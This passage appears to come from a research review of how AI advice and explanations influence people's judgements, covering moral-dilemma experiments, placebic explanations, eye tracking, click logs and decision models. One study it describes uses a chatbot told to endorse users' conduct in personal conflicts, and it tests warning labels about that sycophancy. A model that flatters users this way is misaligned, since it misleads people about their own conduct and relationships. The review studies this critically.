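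Krügel and colleagues think people found the advice plausible largely because they had already followed it. In their view, moral dilemmas are unpleasant, so people gladly take any advice that gets them out of one and then persuade themselves that it was good. As evidence, they report that people who followed advice labelled as ChatGPT's rated its source lower in moral authority than people who followed advice labelled as the moral advisor's, but rated the same words as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 with an argument, and 3.49 against 3.13 without). People who had followed a source with little authority may have made up for it by judging its advice more favorably.

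That comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. Among all participants, the difference between the labels was much smaller, at 0.19 points instead of 0.52 when the advice came with an argument and 0.17 instead of 0.36 when it didn't. Rationalisation could produce this pattern, if people who rejected ChatGPT's advice rated it lower to justify themselves. Selection could also produce it, because if people demand more of a chatbot than of a moral advisor, those who follow the chatbot will mostly be people who found its advice plausible from the start. The "followers" also include people who agreed with the advice before they read it, and so had good reason to find it plausible.

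Krügel and colleagues consider whether people followed ChatGPT's advice because they first found it more plausible. They call this unlikely because it "assumes that randomization failed", leaving more people in the ChatGPT groups who happened to find the advice plausible. This is a mistake, because randomisation makes the groups alike before they see the label. If the label then changes how plausible they find the advice, the groups will differ in this before anyone decides, even though the randomisation worked.

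A label alone can change how sound a piece of text seems. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of online comments, some of which contained fallacies. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the same fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when the comments were labeled as written by a human and 2.53 when they were labeled as written by an AI. Participants had made no decision that they needed to justify. Because the human label led to the higher ratings, this result doesn't explain why people who followed ChatGPT's advice found it more plausible.

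Krügel and colleagues have a better argument. Adding an argument to the advice raised its plausibility by about 0.65 points but did not raise its influence, so at least that part of the plausibility was not why people followed the advice. This reasoning is reasonably sound, but it doesn't show that people invented the plausibility after deciding. They may have correctly noticed that one reply gave reasons and the other didn't, then decided on some other basis. A direct test would have a random half of participants rate the advice before deciding and the other half rate it after. If people invent the plausibility after deciding, ratings should depend on whether they followed the advice mainly in the half who rated it last. Rating the advice first might also change some decisions, which comparing the two halves would show.

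The journal version of the paper, *Justification optional*, makes only the weaker claim that advice "might" offer people an easy way out of a dilemma.

The ratings also weren't answers to a question about why participants followed the advice, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone gave a false reason. If many participants had said the argument convinced them, the results would be evidence against this as a general explanation of why people followed ChatGPT, but a particular participant could still be right. As in the case of the two assassins, the argument could have persuaded her even if the advice would have done so with no argument attached.

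### The same recommendation for different reasons

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, from November 2026, changed which reasons people saw, whereas deleting an argument tests the effect of giving reasons at all. Its 121 participants answered a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors that the researchers had fitted to those answers.

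In one dilemma, someone must choose between a close friend's thirtieth birthday party and preparing a presentation for work. For a participant who puts caring for friends above achievement, one advisor recommended the party because being there shows care. A second also recommended the party, because keeping commitments under pressure builds a strong reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend shouldn't mean turning up exhausted. Participants said which advisor they would want to ask about a decision like this.

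The first two advisors differed only in their reasons, and participants chose them almost equally often, 31% and 29% of the time. The difference was 1.9 percentage points (interval −3.7 to +7.2). Participants chose the third advisor most often, 40% of the time, even though it recommended the option that went against their values.

The small difference between the first two may mean that people don't much care whose values an advisor argues from, or that they hardly noticed because the reasons were too similar. When the researchers showed other people pairs of replies that made the same recommendation, those people rated how different the reasons were at only 3.02 out of 5 on average.

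The study also had no fourth advisor who recommended the opposing option for the opposing reasons, so nobody can tell whether matching reasons matter more when the advisor disagrees with you. It measured which advisor people would hypothetically choose to ask, not how much the advice would have changed their decisions.

When participants explained their choice of overall favourite, the most common reason, which 31 of 95 people gave, was that the advisor matched their own thinking, values or choices. Of these 31, nine had picked the advisor that matched both their values and the decision those values favoured, 12 the one that matched only the decision, and 10 the one that matched only the values. All 31 could have been right, since each had picked an advisor that matched them in some way. But their explanations alone don't show which kind of match they had in mind.

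### Explanations with nothing in them

If people respond to the content of an explanation, an explanation without any should have no effect on them. Psychologists call such explanations "placebic", a term from a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz.

In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) varied the explanation that came with an AI's verdict. About 300 people rated how likely ten health claims were to be true, saw the AI's verdict on each, and rated them again. One group saw only the verdict. A second also saw a poor explanation, which might be vague, support the opposite verdict, or discuss cats when the claim was about humans. A third saw the verdict with a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT. Averaged over the ten claims, 58% of people moved toward the AI's verdict with no explanation, 60% with a poor one and 69% with a plausible one.

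So the poor explanations made no difference, and the plausible ones added about 11 points. Sergeeva and colleagues stress the 58%, and argue that having any AI advice matters more than its quality. Their design can't establish this, because the AI gave everyone the same verdict on a given claim and no group rated the claims twice without advice. Some people would have moved in the AI's direction anyway when rating a claim again. The comparisons between explanations are more reliable, because that movement should be about equal in all three groups.

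Of the people who saw poor explanations, 42% complained about the quality of the advice in their final comments, yet between 41% and 79%, depending on the claim, had moved toward the verdict. The people who complained may largely have been the ones who didn't move, so we would need to compare each person's comments with their ratings to tell how many followed advice they could see was bad.

Experiments on moral dilemmas have had mixed results. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), a chatbot gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its advice. As in the study by Krügel and colleagues, good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did. Absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive, which would suggest that people read them.

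By contrast, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) found in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* that participants conformed much more to an AI when it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning, a difference of 0.80 standard deviations. Several problems weaken this evidence. Each group had only about 40 people, and on the 12 dilemmas that counted toward the result, the AI always took the side that most people reject. Hearing about "harm minimization" may have changed how participants thought about the dilemmas generally, and with this design, that change would count as following the AI. The paper also scores answers as more conforming the closer they are to answers based on an unadvised group. That seems backwards, because the researchers chose the AI's answers to oppose that group's.

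Reasons may make advice more persuasive when they contain information people lack, which would explain most of these results. An explanation of a health claim can provide such information. So could the explanations of factual questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which also increased agreement. Most people can already think of the arguments for and against pushing a stranger off a bridge, so an explanation may tell them little new. But the studies differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have tested this idea by using both factual and moral questions in one experiment.

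People can also give similar ratings to explanations that affect their behaviour differently. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) and a related study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved puzzles with help from an AI agent that gave them either explanations they could act on or placebic ones. They were about equally satisfied with both, but those who got explanations they could act on did better on the puzzles. Krügel and colleagues, by contrast, found a difference in ratings but none in decisions, so neither kind of measure can replace the other.

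### Changing only the label

Researchers can also keep the advice the same and change what people believe about its source. Landes and colleagues found that people rated human advisors as more trustworthy than AI but were equally persuaded by both. Someone relying on those trust ratings would have wrongly predicted that participants would listen more to the humans.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar split in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that had been told to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a longer warning that this can harm relationships. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to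 0.18 standard deviations. Neither had a significant effect on whether people thought they had been in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

The title is more definite than the intervals justify. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that the smallest effect that would matter was 0.15 standard deviations, and that they would conclude a warning had no meaningful benefit only if the interval excluded an effect that large. For belief in being right, the estimates were −0.08 for the shorter warning and −0.09 for the longer one, but the intervals extend to −0.19 and −0.20, so both results are inconclusive by their own rule. The rule does support their conclusion that the longer warning had no meaningful benefit for willingness to repair the relationship. But the longer warning's effect on perceived objectivity was −0.11, hardly different from the −0.09 that they treat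 as no effect. The warnings may have changed perceptions and influence by similar small amounts, with only the change in perceptions reaching significance.

### What these experiments can miss

An experiment can test only the features that somebody thought to vary. After ruling out one explanation, Krügel and colleagues conclude that people took the advice because the dilemma was painful and they welcomed any way out. Every participant faced the same dilemma, so the experiment provides no evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true. Testing it would require an easier problem as well as the trolley problem. Interviews might have suggested other explanations, such as people assuming that the researchers wanted them to use the advice.

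An average effect can also hide differences in how a feature affects people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants could switch to the AI's suggestion after seeing it explained in text or with a chart. When the AI was wrong, people with no experience of AI switched to its answer 73.3% of the time after text explanations. People with experience switched 36.9% of the time after text explanations and 59.0% after bar charts, the format that misled them most. A designer who knew only the averages might choose the wrong format for both groups. The finding is partly descriptive, because researchers can't randomly assign people's past experience with AI.

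An interaction is a difference between two effects. In a design with four equal groups, its standard error is twice that of an average effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many people. This is why the interval around the −11 points is wide. The pull of advice is a difference between two groups, and the argument's contribution is a difference between two pulls. Five features that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and most experiments are too small to show much about any one of them.

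Some of those combinations rarely occur outside an experiment. Chatbots seldom give a one-line verdict on a moral dilemma, and a working medical system would not justify advice about humans by discussing cats. The average effect of a feature depends on the mix of combinations the researchers chose. If an explanation helps only when an AI reports low confidence, and participants see low confidence half the time, the average will greatly overstate the explanation's effect in a system that is nearly always confident.

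Finally, changing one feature often changes others. When Krügel and colleagues deleted the argument, they also made the reply several sentences shorter. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 88% of participants put concern for others above personal success, so in half of the dilemmas the popular third advisor mostly gave people caring reasons for doing what suited them. They may have liked hearing that, whether or not they valued an advisor that disagreed with them, and they preferred the third advisor more strongly in those dilemmas.

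Researchers can sometimes separate such features by varying them independently. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) did this with the source and style of advice, which normally vary together because AI systems, experts and members of online forums write differently. The researchers wrote each piece of advice in all three styles, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. They showed the advice to 285 people with the correct source label, an incorrect one or none. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes the same kind of swap, in which some participants read AI-style advice attributed to an online community and expert-style advice attributed to an AI. If people prefer the expert style whatever the label, their preference comes from the writing rather than the source's reputation. However, participants in the first study only rated the advice,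 including how likely they were to rely on it. The design can separate the effects of style and source on people's impressions, but researchers would need to observe actual financial decisions to measure the effects on reliance.

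## What process tracing adds and what it misses

An experiment can show that people follow an AI's advice more often when it comes with an explanation, but not whether they read the explanation, skimmed it or merely noticed it was there. To find out, researchers record what people do between receiving the advice and giving an answer, a method psychologists call process tracing. Apart from recording people thinking aloud, they mainly track what people click on, where they look, how they move the cursor and how long they take.

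### Information that people have to open

The simplest method is to hide each piece of information behind a label and record which pieces a person opens. If someone never opened the explanation, its content can't have affected her decision, although knowing that an explanation was available might have. Opening the explanation is much weaker evidence that its content did affect her.

The most useful study of this kind was about doctors and did not involve AI. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000) recorded what information 30 family doctors selected while making judgements about prescriptions. The details are in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), the doctoral thesis from which the article appears to draw. The doctors judged how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 100 imaginary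 patients. The screen listed 13 types of information, such as cholesterol level, weight and attitude to treatment, but showed a value only when the doctor pressed a key for it.

Harries then had three sets of numbers for each doctor: how often the doctor opened each item, how much weight it carried in the doctor's judgements, as estimated by policy capturing, and how important the doctor had said it was. The doctors had rated importance about ten months earlier, after judging the same patients with all the information visible. The average correlations were as follows.

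| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Doctors' ratings and how often they opened each item | 0.65 |
| How often they opened each item and its fitted weight | 0.59 |
| Doctors' ratings and fitted weights | 0.46 |

The ratings were significantly closer to what the doctors looked at than to what influenced them. The doctors typically opened about six items per patient, but only about four detectably influenced their judgements.

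What people look at can match what they say matters to them, even when neither reflects what influences their decisions. A nurse might open the AI's explanation every morning and say that it matters to her. The log would be consistent with her account even if the explanation hardly ever changed her forecast.

Harries, Evans and Dennis suggest that doctors know how much they attend to each piece of information. This fits Ericsson and Simon's theory that people can report what they attended to. Harries also considered that doctors may have an ideal model of what should matter, which guides both what they open and what they say afterwards. In the thesis, Harries found support for both accounts. They lead to different predictions about AI advice. If people report their attention, a system that opens every explanation automatically should make them say that explanations influence them more, but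 if they report an ideal, it should make little difference.

These figures cover only 19 of the 30 doctors, because Harries left out ten whose weights had apparently changed between the two sessions and one whose judgements the model fitted badly. The ten-month gap also made the ratings look worse. When Harries compared the ratings with weights from the session in which the doctors gave them, the correlation was 0.55, not significantly different from the 0.59 for opening. So the doctors' own ratings were about as good a guide to influence as a record of what they opened, though neither was very good.

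In the article's other study, 32 doctors tried to pick out their own policies, as Reilly and Doherty's participants had. They recognised the policies they had stated no better than the ones the researchers had fitted to their decisions.

Records of what people open can also show how they search. For 20 doctors, the more items they opened for a patient, the more likely they were to prescribe. Harries infers that they were looking for a reason not to prescribe and stopped when they found one. Three doctors showed the opposite pattern. Final answers alone would not have revealed these patterns. But the way doctors searched did not show how they combined what they found. Doctors who opened different numbers of items for different patients were no more likely than the others to depart from weighting each piece of information and adding up the results.

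Hiding information makes a task less realistic, because people have to uncover each fact deliberately. *Exploring Critical Eye-Tracking Metrics for Identifying Cognitive Strategies* makes this point about displays that reveal information under the cursor, and adds that they may change how people do the task. Hiding information seems to have had little effect in Harries's study, where the average likelihood of prescribing was 33 out of 100 whether or not the information was hidden. With AI advice, hiding the explanation may even be realistic, since many systems show one only on request. How often people open hidden information also depends on the setting. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake.

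### Clicks and reading times

Most software can log clicks and times without special equipment, so logs are the cheapest record and interfere least with ordinary use. *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used logs to study 810 volunteers, who each sorted ten statements about food into facts and myths. Participants could click to see ChatGPT's verdict on a statement and click again for its explanation. The researchers had prepared the verdicts and explanations in advance and made four of the ten verdicts wrong.

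Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how they make decisions. It measured vigilance (searching carefully for information before deciding) and "buckpassing" (leaving decisions to others). At the end, they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they had relied on the AI.

On average, people opened the verdict for 30% of statements and the explanation for 23%. After opening an explanation, they took about 14 seconds to answer. They answered 0.4 seconds faster for each extra point on the 12-point buckpassing scale and about 0.5 seconds slower for each extra point on the vigilance scale. People who scored higher on buckpassing also reported relying on the AI more, and their odds of giving a higher reliance rating were 9% greater per point.

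People who scored high on buckpassing, the tendency to leave decisions to others, reported relying more on the AI but spent less time on its explanations. These findings are compatible, because someone who wants the AI to decide needs its verdict and has little use for its reasons. High scorers also opened the verdict slightly more often than low scorers (33% of the time, against 25%), which fits their reports. But these are group patterns, and they don't show that the individuals who reported more reliance were the ones who relied more.

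Decision style, age, education and the other measured traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in time. Mei and colleagues timed people from the click that opened the explanation to their final answer, so the 14 seconds include any time spent thinking about the statement itself.

Their results also show how easily log data can be misread. Participants agreed with the AI's verdict on 83% of statements when they opened it, but also on 67% when they didn't. The AI can't have influenced their answers in the second case, because they hadn't seen its verdict. The 16-point difference doesn't cleanly measure influence either, because participants chose when to look and may have looked when they were unsure. Hardly anyone pressed a button labelled "Use the AI decision", so a researcher who counted only those clicks would have concluded that almost nobody relied on the AI. Mei and colleagues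 suspect that people ignored the button because the layout was unclear or because they wanted to feel they had made the final decision themselves.

Some researchers collect both logs and written answers. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025) studied people preparing and analysing data with guidance from an AI, an expert or a group of analysts. It treats use of the guidance as behaviour, and trust and reliance as self-report. Collecting both is sensible, but researchers have to decide what to conclude when the two conflict.

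### An explanation open for one second

Suppose the nurse's forecasting system hides a 60-word explanation behind a button. She writes down an estimate of 40, sees the AI's figure of 60, opens the explanation and changes her estimate to 50. She says the explanation convinced her, but the log shows it was open for one second.

People read roughly four words a second, so a log can show that someone had a text open too briefly to read all of it. If she says a point in the last sentence persuaded her, she is almost certainly wrong, unless she had seen the text on another day or the log is faulty.

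However, the log is consistent with three possibilities. She could have seen the words "public holiday" and needed nothing more. The sight of a long explanation might have convinced her, whatever it said, just as some participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment found answers more credible because they came with sources. Or she might have settled on 50 as soon as she saw the AI's figure, then glanced at the explanation and found it sensible.

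An eye tracker could show whether she looked at the words "public holiday", but not whether they changed her estimate. Researchers would learn more by asking her for an extra estimate after she sees the AI's figure but before she can open the explanation. If she had already changed her estimate to 50 by then, the explanation can't have caused the change, although it may have made her more confident. If she was still at 40 and changed to 50 after opening it, the timing supports her account, but she might have changed it anyway after thinking a little longer. To rule that out, researchers would need to take many such nurses and give the explanation to a random half of them.

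If the log had shown the explanation open for 40 seconds, that would not have confirmed her account, because she might have read it closely, struggled to understand it or answered the phone.

### Eye tracking

An eye tracker uses cameras to estimate where someone is looking, often a hundred times a second. Researchers mark regions of the screen, such as the AI's verdict and its explanation, then count fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Unlike click data, eye tracking shows which parts of an open page a person looked at and whether she went back to check the evidence.

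*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 doctors in a simulated ward, which had a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of two drugs for six patients with sepsis, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Four recommendations were safe and two were dangerous. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the system were about to carry them out automatically.

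Doctors fixated on the AI screen about 960 times when the advice was dangerous and 700 times when it was safe. But they did not look significantly more at the AI's explanations, or back at the chart and monitor. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors did not investigate why the advice might be unsafe. Alternatively, the doctors may have just examined the patient and remembered enough to recognise a dangerous dose.

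*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, compared the doctors' gaze with what they said. The doctors' ratings of how useful each of the four types of explanation was did not correlate with how often they looked at it. The number of fixations was also not strongly related to the weight of advice. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports alone miss important parts of how people interact with AI.

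This is weaker evidence against the doctors' ratings than it seems. Only 19 of the 38 doctors had usable gaze data, and a correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. A clear explanation may also be useful and quick to read, so an accurate rating need not match how much a doctor looked at it.

Some recent studies have tried to change where people look. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 medical students and doctors judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. An AI gave advice on each X-ray and was wrong on six. Half the participants could open a card listing what to check on the X-ray, such as a region near the base of the lung. This table compares the two groups on the six X-rays the AI got wrong.

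| When the AI was wrong | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Looks back and forth between advice and X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Seconds looking at the X-ray | 4.26 | 5.12 |
| Correctly rejected the AI's advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

People with the card looked back and forth about 40% more, but they correctly rejected the AI's advice only about nine more times in roughly 168 decisions. Han and colleagues do not treat that difference as evidence of better diagnosis. A study that measured only gaze could easily have made the card look like a great success.

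The way researchers summarise gaze can also change the conclusion. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), the median share of fixations on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5% when the AI's advice came with explanations. The paper suggests that explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But a share can fall just because there is something else to read. Someone who looks at the plan for 60 seconds and at everything else for 25 gives the plan 71% of her time. If she also spends 10 seconds on an explanation, the plan's share drops to 63%, although she has checked it for just as long. In Han and colleagues' study, the time people spent on the X-ray went up but its share hardly changed.

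Eye tracking makes a study less realistic than logging does. In the simulated ward, the doctors wore camera glasses connected to a laptop in a backpack. People who know their gaze is being recorded may also read more carefully than usual. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* raises the open problem of how to learn which parts of an explanation people look at without making them aware of the measurement.

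### Cursor paths

In a cursor-tracking study, the two possible answers sit apart on the screen, and software records the cursor's path as the person moves to one of them. *Movement tracking of psychological processes*, a tutorial on the method, explains that it focuses on how people combine information and form a preference, while most other process-tracing methods focus on how people acquire information.

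Suppose a loan officer must choose between "approve" on the left and "reject" on the right, and the AI recommends rejecting. She approves the loan, but her cursor first drifts to the right. This suggests the advice attracted her before she overrode it, which her final answer would not show. A common measure of this drift is the area between the cursor's path and a straight line to her answer. *Pause before action* uses this measure and interprets a smaller area as less conflict between the options.

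Averaging mouse paths across trials can suggest conflict on trials where there was none. If the officer goes straight to "approve" eight times out of ten, and twice heads for "reject" before swerving back, her average path has a gentle curve. It looks as though she felt slightly torn every time, when she changed her mind twice. Tonn, Schaaf and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling decision errors from action execution in mouse-tracking studies*, warn that averages mix the effects of decisions people were still making when they started moving with influences on the movement itself. They recommend looking at single trials.

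Cursor tracking also works only if people are still deciding while they move the mouse. An officer who thinks for a minute and decides before reaching for the mouse will leave a straight line, however torn she was. The method therefore suits quick choices between two answers better than decisions that involve reading a page of advice.

### Why looking at advice is not the same as using it

People can look at something without using it, which limits what all of these records can show. They may look for a long time because they are interested, doubtful or confused. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 comparative studies, therefore did not treat longer viewing as evidence of trust, understanding or mental effort unless other evidence supported that interpretation. Han and colleagues similarly caution that looking back and forth may reflect uncertainty or a more demanding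 screen.

In the simulated ward, doctors looked more at dangerous advice and also rejected it more often. A researcher who used gaze as a measure of reliance would have wrongly concluded that doctors relied more on the dangerous advice.

Even a strong correlation between looking at an explanation and following the advice doesn't show what caused what. Reading the explanation might persuade people to accept the advice, or people who already want to accept it might read the explanation to reassure themselves. A difficult case could also make people both read more and defer more. Recording the order of events helps, because an explanation opened after the final answer can't have caused it. But people often lean towards an answer well before they enter it, so an explanation opened before the final answer may still have come too late to influence it.

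Randomly changing what people see doesn't fully solve the problem. If a larger study found that Han and colleagues' card clearly improved decisions, the card would have caused the improvement, but the extra looking might not have. The card also told people what fluid around the lungs looks like, which could have helped them even if they had looked no longer. To conclude that the extra looking improved decisions, researchers would have to assume that the card affected decisions only by making people look longer, which seems implausible here.

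### Models of response times

A response time on its own has the same ambiguity, since a slow answer may come from careful thought or from confusion. Some researchers try to learn more by fitting a model to people's choices and response times together. In the drift–diffusion model, which *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) sets out, a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough for one of two answers:

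$$dX_t = v\,dt + dW_t$$

Here X is the evidence so far, v is the average rate at which it builds up, and dW is random noise. If the two answers are accepting and rejecting the AI's advice, the person accepts when X reaches an upper boundary a and rejects when it reaches 0. X starts at a fraction z of the way from 0 to a, which represents the person's initial lean. The model also allows a fixed amount of time for seeing the question and pressing the button.

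Suppose two loan officers both accept the AI's advice 70% of the time. The first starts 70% of the way towards accepting (z = 0.7), and nothing she considers favours either answer (v = 0). The second starts in the middle, but what she considers tends to favour the advice. With a starting point of 0.5, the chance of accepting is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-va}}$$

so if a is 2, a rate of about 0.42 gives 70%. Their switching rates could be identical, but their response times would differ. The first officer's quick answers would nearly all be acceptances, while her slowest would split about evenly. The second would accept about 70% of the time whether she was quick or slow. The model could therefore distinguish a habit of leaning towards the AI from a favourable judgement of its advice, which the officers themselves might describe in the same words.

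*A race to belief* (2025) applied this model to choices between AI and human informants. People tended to choose the AI in situations that called for knowledge and the human in social ones. The estimated starting point was 0.52 in both, close to the middle, but evidence built up towards the AI in knowledge situations and towards the human in social ones. This suggests that people had no general lean towards either and responded to the situation. The study examined whom people would consult, but not how far the answer would influence them.

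*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* used a related model, in which evidence for each answer builds up separately and the person chooses the first answer to reach its threshold. In both experiments, evidence built up at about the same rate whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

These conclusions depend on the model being roughly right. The basic version assumes that evidence builds up at a steady average rate and that the person needs the same amount of it throughout. That is plausible for a choice that takes a second or two, but much less so for someone who spends 14 seconds reading an explanation, has a new thought halfway through and starts again. Fitting the model also takes many comparable decisions. Grenke, Scherbaum and Schoemann (2025), in *Exploring the synthesis of mouse cursor tracking and drift diffusion modeling*, tried to avoid needing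 so many decisions by predicting the model's values from cursor movements, but they used a simple task about moving dots.

Parameter names can also suggest more than the model establishes. The model can show that something favoured the advice after an officer saw it, but not what that was. An officer who thinks "the computer is usually right" on every case might show the same build-up of evidence as one who weighs the AI's reasons.

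### Models of reliance

Other models leave out response times and use people's decisions to try to infer how they use advice. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) models how someone decides and treats AI assistance as a change to that model. This approach predicted people's decisions better than the alternatives it was compared with, across different forms of assistance. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) describes a model that uses a person's history with an AI to predict whether she will rely on it next, with or without a cue about its reliability.

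Such predictions could help a designer decide when to show a warning. They are weaker as explanations, because different strategies can produce the same decisions. A model might correctly predict that the nurse will move halfway towards the AI's figure, but not show whether she averages out of habit or judges each explanation and usually finds it half convincing. If the model gets her unaided decisions wrong, its estimate of the AI's influence may also include changes she would have made anyway.

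*Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how much such an inference can depend on small choices. For some of its data, the paper estimated how often people accepted advice by comparing a group that received it with one that did not. Suppose 40% of people without advice disagree with the AI about a case, and only 25% of people with advice do. The estimated acceptance rate is then 15/40, or 37.5%. This assumes that the advice never makes people disagree with the AI when they would otherwise have agreed.

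When people given advice agreed with the AI less often than people without it, the researchers set the acceptance rate for that case to zero. This is reasonable for a single case, since nobody can accept advice a negative number of times. But if the advice had no effect, chance would push the estimated rates for some cases above zero and others below it. Replacing the negative rates with zeros and then averaging would make it look as though people had accepted some of the advice.

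## Whether people know how much the advice moved them

Outside a study, the nurse would see the AI's 60 without first writing down her own 40. She would enter 50 and then have to work out what she would have entered on her own. She might correctly name the explanation as her reason for going up and still wrongly believe that she would have entered 48 without any advice.

Neither of the main views gives much reason to expect a forecaster to know how much an AI's advice moved her. If people reconstruct their reasons from plausible theories, she will judge her own suggestibility by what she thinks a sensible person would do, and probably guess low. On Ericsson and Simon's account, she cannot remember what she would have forecast without the advice, because she never made that forecast. Sceptics would take her mistake as further evidence that people cannot observe their own decisions, while defenders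 of self-reports would attribute it to the question.

### Moral advice from ChatGPT

The best-known evidence comes from *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). This study preceded their experiment on arguments and used the same two labels (ChatGPT or a moral advisor) and the same kind of contradictory advice. Some participants judged the footbridge dilemma, as in the later experiment, and others judged the "switch" version, in which someone diverts the trolley towards one person instead of five. Afterwards, 80% of the 767 people in the analysis said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

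Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of ChatGPT's advice. Scimex's press summary, *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, goes a little further and describes the 80% as people who said the advice had not influenced them. But someone can be sure she would have made the same judgement anyway and still know that the advice made her more confident in it.

The 80% figure seems damning because the advice had such a large effect. Krügel and colleagues report in their later paper on arguments that, in the footbridge case, 63% of people endorsed pushing the stranger when ChatGPT had argued for it, and 25% when it had argued against it. So for at least 38% of people, the answer depended on which advice they got.

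That does not mean that the advice changed 38% of the answers. Take a man who says "push" if ChatGPT argues for it and "don't push" if it argues against. Without advice he would have said one or the other, so only one of the two kinds of advice could have changed his answer, and he had an even chance of getting the other kind. Suppose that b% of people would endorse pushing without advice, where b is somewhere between 25 and 63. Advice in favour then changed at least (63 − b)% of the answers in its group, and advice against changed at least (b − 25)% in the other. With groups of equal size, the average is

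$$\frac{(63 - b) + (b - 25)}{2} = \frac{38}{2} = 19\%$$

If the advice led nobody to do the opposite, 19% is the actual share of changed answers, not just a minimum. Since 20% of participants said they would have judged differently without the advice, everyone whose answer changed could have admitted it.

The comparison is rough because the 20% covers both dilemmas and both labels, while the 19% covers only ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge dilemma. With the moral advisor label, the footbridge figures were 72% and 17%, so at least 27.5% of answers changed. The advice seems to have had less effect in the switch dilemma, which would bring the overall figure back down. The 19% is also subject to sampling error, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 26% if the 767 people were spread evenly over the groups. Still, the 80% alone isn't enough to conclude that people underestimated the advice's effect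 on them.

Only 67% of participants thought that the others would have made the same judgement without advice, fewer than said so of themselves, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. Krügel and colleagues reasonably interpret this as overconfidence, since most people cannot be much less suggestible than average. But it doesn't show whether participants were more accurate about themselves or about others.

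### The judgements people say they would have made

Krügel and colleagues also ran a better test, which gets less attention than the 80% figure. Participants said whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice. The dilemma had only two answers, so anyone who said no must have believed she would have chosen the other one. Advice was assigned at random, so the two groups should have been alike before they read it. If people could discount the advice's effect, the judgements they believed they would have made without it would split in about the same proportions in both groups.

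Jørgensen (2023), in *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*, quotes Ostermaier as saying that the judgements people say they would have made without the advice "still differ depending on that advice". This difference was statistically significant for both dilemmas and both labels. It was significantly smaller than the difference in the judgements people had actually given in only one of the four cases, the footbridge dilemma with the moral advisor.

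Suppose that ChatGPT advised 100 people to push and 100 not to, and that 40 in each group would have endorsed pushing without advice. The first row below uses the percentages for ChatGPT in the footbridge case. The other rows show the hypothetical judgements we would see if people answered in different ways.

| Number endorsing pushing | Advised to push | Advised not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements after the advice | 63 | 25 | 38 |
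| Hypothetical, if everyone the advice changed says so | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Hypothetical, if a random fifth say they would have differed | 58 | 35 | 23 |
| Hypothetical, if nobody says so | 63 | 25 | 38 |

Even if people had admitted at random that they would have judged differently without the advice, the gap would have shrunk, because most people had followed the advice and so most of these admissions would come from them. For the gap to stay at 38 when a fifth of people admitted this, half of that fifth must have gone against the advice. They would be claiming that ChatGPT's argument for pushing had put them off pushing. A few people may react that way, but it would be strange if as many did as were persuaded. More likely, some of them misread the question or answered carelessly.

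The results suggest that people did not acknowledge a good part of the advice's influence, and that those who said the advice had changed their answer were often not the people whose answer it had changed. The results don't establish that people did worse than chance, because with roughly 100 people in each group, a gap could shrink by a fair amount without the change being statistically significant.

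One serious alternative explanation is that the result comes from who was excluded. As in their later experiment, Krügel and colleagues left out people who failed the questions about who had advised them and what the advice was, and here only 41% of the 1,851 people recruited passed. Someone who was always going to say that pushing is wrong might misremember an argument for pushing as having agreed with her, fail the check and be excluded, whereas she would pass if she had read an argument against pushing. The people left in the "advised to push" group would then have been keener on pushing from the start, and their hypothetical judgements would differ from the other group's even if all those judgements were accurate. Repeating the test on all 1,851 people would show how much the exclusions matter.

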